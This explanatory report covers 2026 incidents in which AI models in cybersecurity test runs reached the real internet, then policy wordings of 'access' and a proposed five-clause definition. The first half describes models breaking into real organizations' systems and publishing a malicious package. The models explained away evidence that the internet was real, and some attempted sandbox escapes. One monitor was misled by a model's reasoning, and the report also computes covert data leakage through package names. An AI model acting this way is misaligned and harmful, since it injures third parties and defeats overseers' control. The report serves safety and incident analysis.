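On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations.

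All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular had built. In these exercises, a model receives a fictional story and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Neither company knew that the environment was online.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents now totaled seven runs, involving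 four models that had reached different conclusions about where they were.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time on the intended target, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognized the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. It attacked the company in four runs. Anthropic later replayed one of these runs and paused it to question the model. Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none.

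Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

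An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then broke into an unrelated organization's system. Later it recognized a real company's name, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

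The model in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, never described its surroundings as simulated. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine that it assumed was part of the exercise.

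The models made two different mistakes. Mythos 5 and the research model assumed that whatever they could reach was not the real internet, while the two Opus models assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. Both assumptions would have been harmless if the machines had been offline, as the models were told in the prompt.

### Anthropic changes its reading

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said its models had been misinformed and had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as simulated. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

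By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It now saw two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run out of context and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. For the research model, the figures were 66% out of context and 31% while it was testing its surroundings.

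This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the separate copies had not read the false claim. A model that trusts its prompt has a good reason to doubt the first signs of a real connection. Suppose it puts the chance that the internet is real at 1%, then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise from 1 : 99 to

3⁵ : 99 = 243 : 99,

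which is a probability of about 71%. A realistic simulation would produce many of the same signs, so each might be weaker than this. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, and it kept explaining signs away one at a time instead of letting them add up.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs after editing what the models had seen. When it added signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The model stopped publishing by its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated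 way to publish in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In the unedited replays, it kept engaging with the real company 69% of the time, sometimes only by reading pages. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), which makes sense because the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

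The research model's decision to stop was weak grounds for optimism. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was.

Anthropic's other methods gave less decisive results. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told the operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts it did not express, but the tools used for this can produce false explanations. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

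The false claim about the environment probably made the behavior more likely, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Some outside observers still blame the test environment above all. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a model behaving aggressively in what it understands to be an exercise is doing what it was asked to do, and that the missing containment was the supplier's problem. None of these attacks would have happened on a closed machine, and Anthropic agrees. But Constantin's argument does not explain why Mythos 5 went ahead after acknowledging that its target might be real, or why Opus 4.7 never checked whether it had permission. Mythos 5 also gave invalid excuses in the AISI incident that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, where testers had opened the connection on purpose.

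### How newer models behave

To test whether other models would do the same, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Scope means the targets and actions an AI system has been told it is allowed for a task, and the network boundaries it has been told to stay within. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system or planting malicious software. In separate tasks unrelated to hacking, it counted attempts to escape a simulated sandbox.

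| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models here, did much better than Mythos 5. In the hacking exercise, however, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so those results seem to reflect one unusually bad model more than steady progress. Anthropic thinks it contributed to Mythos 5's poor results by leaving out some alignment training, which it feared would make the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. The sandbox results do show newer models improving.

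The percentages come from an exercise designed to provoke bad behavior, so they don't estimate what the models would do in ordinary use. Anthropic also doesn't know how often users give models impossible tasks with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. If they recognize tests, their lower rates of bad behavior may not carry over to real systems.

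### The August rules for outside testers

On 31 August Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The rules are sensible, but the incidents suggest that some would have helped much more than others.

A rule that tests have no internet access by default would not have helped alone, because everybody at Anthropic already thought these tests were offline. The requirement to verify the configuration before each evaluation was the important one, though its effectiveness depends on where the tester checks. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection, which a simple check would have found. The other three models reached the internet through something they discovered during the exercise, so a check from their starting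 machine might have found nothing. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. A check before the run could still have missed both problems here, because the research model's target was working when its run began and Opus 4.6 disabled its own target partway through. A tester could have foreseen the research model's problem by noticing that the target would run for only 24 hours, while runs could last up to 34. A reliable way to give up would have addressed both problems. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to end a broken task without penalty, the model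 ended it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

The rules require every prompt to state which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope. Such a statement would probably have made the most difference to Opus 4.7, which took permission into account. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the instructions in that exercise gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. They did not state that everything else was off limits, and the model treated a matching name as enough.

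A rule given at the start of a long run can become less effective as the run goes on, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In the simulated exercise, the two newest models did something severely harmful in about a third of runs even though the scope was stated. Software that repeats the scope before risky actions might therefore work better than one paragraph at the top of the prompt, although Anthropic has not tested this over a whole run.

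Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than claims. Evidence of a working connection contradicts the claim "You do not have internet access", and Mythos 5 resolved the contradiction by deciding that the connection was fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" avoids this problem because it applies even if the connection works. A model could still argue that a simulated internet doesn't count, and in Anthropic's stress tests models did reinterpret explicit prohibitions, for example by reasoning that publishing a package on a registry is not attacking it. A better prompt might give the instruction and add that a working connection would be a mistake, which the model should report before doing anything else.

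Finally, testers have to monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model leaves its scope. Anthropic's blocking classifier, built in August, reliably caught the behavior when tested on the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor should therefore get its information about the environment from the testers rather than the model.

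### Why absence of access is hard to prove

A tester can prove that a connection exists by using it once, but failing to connect proves only that one route was closed at one moment. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A long series of runs in which nothing went wrong is poor evidence that an environment meets this standard. If one run in 23,500 goes wrong, and runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 runs all look clean is

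(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

It would take about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one incident. The connection may have been open in far more runs than the few in which a model misused it, because a model making progress on its intended target has little reason to look elsewhere.

Testing the connection directly is much quicker. Before each evaluation, a tester can try to reach an outside server from every machine in the environment, using every account and password the model could find there. The tester should also deliberately open a connection and confirm that the check detects it, because if the check is broken, the environment will always appear closed. A network log kept outside the environment can catch routes nobody thought of, provided it records all traffic.

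Irregular says it normally checks that a fictional company's name does not match a real one, but missed the match in this case. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new web addresses all the time and an earlier check goes out of date.

Searches of old records can miss incidents. METR (2026) reported in August that it had "no evidence" of agents hacking outsiders after an initial scan of its evaluations, and promised a fuller update. This caution was appropriate because Anthropic's first scan had only seemed complete.

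Missing records can make a rate look too low if incidents were more common in them than in the records that were found. Anthropic does not give the size of the set it missed. If that set contained 3,000 runs, the one incident among them would be a rate of one in 3,000, almost eight times as high as in the first review. Combining the two sets would then give 7 / 144,006, or about one in 20,600. Dividing the seven runs by all 481 million transcripts would give one in 69 million, which is meaningless because so many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Irregular's own figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, uses a different total. Nobody has published the rate that matters, which is the share of runs with an open connection in which the model attacked outsiders.

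A lack of complaints is no better as evidence, since neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies have a duty to report incidents only once they know about them, and that finding out can be very expensive.

### When each company relies on the other

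Anthropic wrote the claim in the prompt, but it was false on the machines Irregular built. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular sometimes provides internet access on purpose because real attackers use the internet, so an open connection would not necessarily have looked wrong to its staff. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests. Lahav also mentioned time pressure, as Irregular usually has to finish thousands of simulations in two or three days.

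Two companies are safer than one only if both check for an open connection. If each would notice it nine times out of ten, and they check independently, both will miss it only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if each assumes that the other has checked, neither checks and they miss it every time.

The same unchecked setting affected Irregular's other customers. OpenAI's models also received the false claim, and one attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In September, Constantin reports, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular said all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue.

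After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains that Irregular gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements. He also objects to treating several break-ins with the same cause as one incident.

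A shared document will help only if it assigns someone to test the connections. One company should do the testing and give the other the results before the first run, including which machines it tested, which destinations it tried to reach, and when.

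## How laws, company rules and pledges word the restriction

American courts have disagreed for decades about what counts as "access", and companies and governments now write rules and pledges about AI that depend on that word or similar terms. None of the best-known wordings restricts all five routes that connect an AI system with the world: a network connection, a request that only reads data, a program that acts on the system's text, a person who acts on its advice, and the information the system receives.

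### Entering a computer or sending it a message

American hacking laws make accessing a computer without authorization a crime. Florida passed the first in 1978, Congress followed in 1984, and by 1999 every state had one. Most of these laws left "access" undefined. In *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), the law professor Orin Kerr described two ways to read the word. On the virtual reading, a computer is like a building, and people access it by getting inside, for instance with a password. On the physical reading, computers are machines that exchange messages, and people access one by sending it a request that it processes.

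The two readings often give different answers. Someone who requests a login page has accessed the computer on the physical reading, but not on the virtual one, which treats the page as a locked door they have yet to open. An AI agent that fetches a public web page clearly accesses the site's computer on the physical reading. Whether it does so on the virtual reading is unclear, because visiting a public site could be like entering an open shop or like looking through its window from the street.

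In *State v. Allen* (1996), the Supreme Court of Kansas had to decide how to read the word "access" in state law. Anthony Allen had used his computer to dial a telephone company's modems, some of which showed a banner saying that access was restricted. There was no proof that he had tried a password. The company spent $23,796, mostly on better security, and prosecutors called this damage. They also relied on the state's definition of access, which began "approach, instruct, communicate with, store data in, retrieve data from".

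The court refused to apply the definition. The offence required "gaining" access, and reading "access" as "approach" would have made the crime too vague for anyone to obey. The court held that, in the ordinary sense of the word, Allen could not have gained access without getting past the banner. It also approved the trial judge's analogy that looking at a no-trespassing sign on a gate does not damage the gate, even if the owner then buys a new lock.

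Washington's highest court had reached the opposite result with almost the same definition. Joseph Riley's computer had dialled a telephone company and tried random six-digit codes, and the court held that each attempt "approached" the company's switch. One difference between the cases is that Riley had guessed at codes, but Kerr thinks it matters more that the Washington judges pictured a computer as a machine that receives messages, while the Kansas judges pictured it as a space with a door. In a case about junk email, a federal court went further and held that the sender of an email accesses every computer it passes through. By that standard, any chatbot that answers people over the internet is involved in accessing several computers with each reply, so a "no access" rule would forbid the chatbot.

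The Kansas Legislature's *1997 Session Laws of Kansas Ch. 66* (1997) later replaced "gaining or attempting to gain access to" with "accessing or attempting to access" in one offence, which removed wording that part of the court's reasoning relied on. By the time of the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2711* (2004), the definition of "access" no longer included "approach", but it still included "communicate with", which on its face covers requesting a login page.

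### Gates and purposes

The federal law, now called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), also punishes people who have permission to use a computer but exceed that permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding it. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. He used his own valid password, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

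In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Van Buren had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as a closed folder. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Someone who opens a folder they are allowed to open does not exceed authorized access, even if their motive is bad.

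The same distinction is useful for AI systems. Suppose a company lets a coding agent read its customer records to fix a fault, and the agent uses them to write advertisements. The agent has disobeyed its instructions, but it was allowed access to every record it used. Unlike a block on access, a rule about purposes works only if the agent obeys it. The court also noticed that under the government's reading, guilt could depend on whether an employer had phrased a policy as a limit on "use" or on "access". Developers can easily confuse the two when they write restrictions into prompts.

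The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* reports that the judges did not decide whether a gate has to be technical or could also be a written policy. The digital rights group EFF found this odd because most of the opinion seems to require that someone defeat a technological limit. Only a technical gate helps confine an AI system that ignores policies.

### Whose access is it when an AI shops?

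Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account, with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

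The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. Its decision depended on how the assistant works. When a customer asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then contacts Amazon. On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon themselves, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers. The court treated the customer as the one accessing them, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

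California's hacking law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Amazon's claim under this law failed too, because the law also applies only to a person who causes the access.

Unlike the court, a security engineer would say that the AI has direct access to the customer's Amazon account, because the assistant's instructions run automatically in the browser. Under the court's meaning of "access", Perplexity could truthfully state that its AI does not access Amazon, even while it fills shopping baskets there. The ruling is a sensible answer to who should be liable under a hacking law, but using its meaning of "access" in a safety rule would be a serious mistake.

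The law may also treat AI agents differently even when they behave the same way. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a company might still count as accessing a website if its own servers contact the site or if it controls its agent more closely. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent browses from a hosted computer instead of the customer's laptop, so a court could treat it differently from Comet.

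*Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2015) had proposed another test for accounts behind a login, under which access is unauthorized unless it is by "the authenticated user or his agent". This test seems to favour Perplexity if software can be an agent in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit avoided that question by treating the assistant as a tool.

On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling rested on a particular account of how Comet's messages travel, so evidence against that account could matter a great deal.

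Amazon now relies more on contract law, which the ruling left available. It has also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, with a notice that "unauthorized" AI agents violate terms its customers have accepted. Contract claims can work. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop hiQ from collecting public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent ban over its user agreement. However, contracts shift the risk to customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks on the blog that published McCarthy's analysis whether Amazon could now sue the people who use such agents.

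### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act uses much broader wording. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its outputs, which include "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". A recommendation has no effect on a physical environment until a person or machine acts on it, so the definition includes indirect influence. A chatbot without tools and a program that advises a doctor are both AI systems under the Act.

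The definition can be this broad because it only determines which systems the Act regulates and does not prohibit anything. But it is little help in restricting access, because it covers both an isolated system that only answers questions and an agent that can use a bank account.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act contains a narrower test of influence. Certain uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, normally count as high-risk, but a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A program that converts applications into one file format would probably be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not, even if a manager makes every appointment. Advice can therefore count as material influence even when a person makes the final decision, but the Act leaves regulators and courts to decide what "materially" means.

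Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One criterion covers the model's abilities, its autonomy and "the tools it has access to", but the Act does not define a tool. The Act also presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that this threshold doesn't count what happens after training, including the software that turns a modest model into a powerful agent. Giving a browser to an old model doesn't change its training total, so the European Commission would have to notice the browser and weigh it under the annex.

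The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. It lists access to tools, including other AI systems, as a source of systemic risk, along with access to computing power and physical systems. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate models with the tools the models are expected to have in use. The Code also treats harmful manipulation, including of people who make high-stakes decisions, as a separate risk, which a model can pose even without tools.

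### What companies test and what they restrict

The largest AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aims to equip models in tests with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Scaffolding is the software around a model, including its tools. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to measure what a capable attacker could get out of a model with the best scaffolding available. The framework also lists limits on what the surrounding system lets a model do as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model.

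In these documents, testers give a model tools to find out how dangerous it could become, while engineers remove tools to make a product safer. Testing with tools is sensible even for a model that a company plans to release without any, because a customer, or a thief who steals the weights, can write the missing software in an afternoon. But a framework's assessment of a model then describes its abilities with tools, and gives little information about what a particular copy can access.

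Neither framework defines internet access precisely enough for an engineer to check it. Narrower rules come closer, such as those Anthropic issued in August 2026 for its outside testers, which permit one named connection by default. Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, so its framework covers persuasion but doesn't class it as access.

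### Human control of military decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording appeared in summaries of the meeting, not in a treaty, and neither government agreed to inspections.

The pledge rules out a computer that launches missiles by itself. Whether it permits AI advice depends on what "control" requires. A president who reads an AI system's warning and acts on it within a minute satisfies the pledge if control means only that a person gives the order, but may not if the person must also be able to judge the warning.

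An invented early-warning system shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

(0.99 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%.

An officer who knows only that the system "detects 99% of attacks" may believe an attack is almost certain. The officer is free to refuse but has little useful control, because the decision rests on a belief that came from the system.

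People have sometimes made good use of such freedom. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five approaching American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the report. The 2024 pledge does not require the outside knowledge or second source of evidence that Petrov had.

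The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review is better worded. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to the advice the president receives. A person would therefore have to take part in producing a warning, though that person might not understand it.

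The latest understanding between the United States and China covers a broader subject but is vaguer. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

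"Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved. But the understanding covers all military decisions, most of which are too frequent for a president to consider each one. Because the understanding has no text, no one can show that either government has broken it. Taking advice from AI is consistent with the understanding on almost any reading, and with the 2024 pledge if it is read literally.

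### The wordings compared

The table gives the most natural reading of each wording. "Covers" means that the wording, if used as a definition of access, would include the route.

| Wording | Network connection | Read-only request | Program acting on text | Person taking advice | Incoming information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas before 1997, read literally: "approach, instruct, communicate with" | Covers | Covers | Unclear | Does not cover | Covers what the system retrieves |
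| CFAA after *Van Buren* and the August 2026 ruling | Covers a person's entry through a closed gate | Does not cover public pages | Mostly does not cover | Does not cover | Covers information taken from closed areas |
| AI Act, Article 3: outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Covers | Probably covers | Covers | Covers | Mentions inputs but does not limit them |
| AI Act, Annex XIII: "the tools it has access to" | Covers if a tool uses it | Covers | Unclear | Does not cover | Covers what tools bring in |
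| Google DeepMind: "scaffolding and other augmentations" | Covers if testers include it | Covers if testers include it | Covers if testers include it | Separate threshold for manipulation | Covers what the added tools bring in |
| "No internet access" | Covers | Covers | Does not cover | Does not cover | Covers only what comes over the internet |
| 2024 nuclear pledge: "human control over the decision" | Does not cover | Does not cover | Covers a program that could launch | Unclear | Does not cover |
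| November 2026 understanding: humans "always involved" | Does not cover | Does not cover | Covers a program that decides alone | Requires a person, but does not limit advice | Does not cover |

Annex XIII is hard to apply to a program that acts on a model's text, because nobody has to call the program a tool. The online shop's payment program is not on any list of tools, so a regulator who asked the developer for such a list would miss it. If "tool" means anything that turns the model's output into an action without a person deciding, the annex covers the payment program. That reading fits the annex's purpose better, since the risk to the shop's money is the same whether or not the program is called a tool.

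Kerr (2003) notes that one offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not depend on access. It punishes sending a command that causes damage without authorization. Someone who planted text to make a payment program misbehave might commit that offence without entering any computer. But the offence covers only damage, and only a person who sends the command, so it does not limit what an AI system can cause by mistake.

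Article 3 should cover read-only requests, though this is debatable. A request to fetch a page does not look like a prediction or a recommendation, but the article introduces its list of outputs with "such as", so the list is open-ended. The request also leaves text in the site's log, and on a badly built site it may delete something. These effects count because the definition depends on what outputs can do rather than what their author intended.

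Laws, company rules and pledges are weakest at restricting the information that reaches an AI system. Hacking laws protect the owner of a secret from the person who obtains it, and military pledges concern what people decide. None of the wordings limits a model's training text or what users paste into a prompt. They were written mainly to protect the world from what a system does, not to limit what it knows.

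### A definition in five clauses

A stricter wording can address each route separately. Under the following draft, an AI system's access counts as restricted only if all five clauses hold.

1. A written list names the assets to protect, including computers, accounts, machines, records and decisions. The "system" means the model and the software that carries out its tool calls.
2. Data leaves the system only by listed routes. The list gives the destination and the largest permitted volume for each route, and what the service at the other end can itself reach. A request to read something counts as data leaving.
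3. No program acts on the system's output unless the list names it, its rights and the worst effect it could have. Where the output bears on a listed decision, a named person makes the decision, sees relevant evidence that did not come from the system, and has time to refuse.
4. Information enters the system only from listed sources. These include training data, prompts, files, tool results, sensors and scores from training.
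5. Before first use and after every change, a named person who does not run the system tries the forbidden routes from inside it. Logs that the system cannot alter record its traffic. If a check is missed or fails, the system stops.

Clause 1 defines where the system ends, which determines whether an effect counts as direct access or indirect influence. Clause 2 covers both a connection and the service behind it. Only Clause 3 covers people who act on the system's answers, and it requires more than the military pledges do.

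#### A chatbot

The shop's chatbot can only send text to the chat application. The protected assets are the live shop, its customers' records and its money. Under clause 2, the application must not load images from addresses in a reply, because loading one would send a request the chatbot had written. Under clause 3, the programmer may copy suggestions into the shop's code after running tests that the chatbot did not write. Clause 4 requires the shop to remove customers' names from error messages before anyone pastes the messages into the chat.

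These requirements are easy to check, and they cover a change that a "no tools" rule would miss. If another department connects a payment program to the chatbot's replies, the chatbot still has no tools, but the shop is in breach of clause 3 until someone lists the program and limits the refunds it can issue.

#### A coding agent with package access

Suppose a coding agent may install software from a mirror holding 5,000 fixed packages. The agent chooses a package by name, so each request carries at most log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits. An ordinary job that installs 41 packages could therefore send

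41 × 12.3 ≈ 504 bits,

which is almost enough for two 256-bit secret keys. If the mirror runs on the developer's own machines and has no other connections, those bits go no further than the mirror's log. If it forwards requests to a public registry, strangers could receive them.

OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 would have failed clause 2. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a package service that did, and that service let them store files for one another. A developer filling in the list would have had to record both facts. Doing so would have shown how much depended on the service having no flaws, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaws it had.

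Packages also fall under clause 4, since they bring in code and documentation that other people wrote. A build system that installs them and publishes the finished software falls under clause 3. The developer could meet that clause by letting one program install packages and another publish the software, with a person approving each release.

#### A forecast for officials

In the last case, the AI system has no tools, no network connection and almost no output. Each week, a banking regulator asks it how many of a small bank's 1,000 savers will withdraw their money. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, which carries about 10 bits, so a year of answers carries about 520 bits. Officials read the answers when they decide whether to close the bank.

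This system complies with a rule of "no internet access" and has no tools that would count under Annex XIII. It would also meet the standard of the nuclear pledge, if that were applied to banking, because a human is in control. Yet one wrong number in its forecast could lead officials to close a solvent bank. Under clause 3, the officials must also see the bank's daily balances, obtained from the bank itself, and have at least a few days to compare them with the forecast.

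Clause 4 matters here because it counts training scores as incoming information. The regulator could avoid rewarding self-fulfilling forecasts by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle.

The regulator can use Clause 5 to test the machine's connections, but not whether the officials decide independently. To test their independence, it could give twenty officials an old case and show the forecast to only ten of them. If eight of the ten who see the forecast vote to close the bank, and two of the ten who don't see it do, the forecast has changed the decision for roughly six people in ten. This would measure the forecast's influence but not show whether it was harmful, since the forecast may have contained true and important information.

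### What still needs judgement

Somebody has to decide which assets go on the list. The shop's owner will include the payment account but may overlook the customers' opinions, which the chatbot can also affect. Listing every possible effect would forbid useful answers, but a short list leaves out harms that nobody expected.

Evidence that "did not come from the system" is harder to find than the phrase suggests. The bank's daily balances qualify, but an analyst's report may not if the analyst drafted it with the same model or another trained on similar text. If two reports agree for this reason, the second gives the officials very little additional evidence. The regulator would have to trace each report's origin and decide how much shared origin to allow.

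The time a person needs also varies. A few days may be enough to consider a bank's closure, while an officer facing a possible missile attack has minutes. In the missile case, a government cannot satisfy clause 3 by adding time, so it must choose better independent sensors, a slower response or no AI advice.

Finally, the regulator has to decide how to test whether officials still check the forecasts. It could plant a false forecast, but it would have to be confident of catching the mistake before an official closed a bank because of it.
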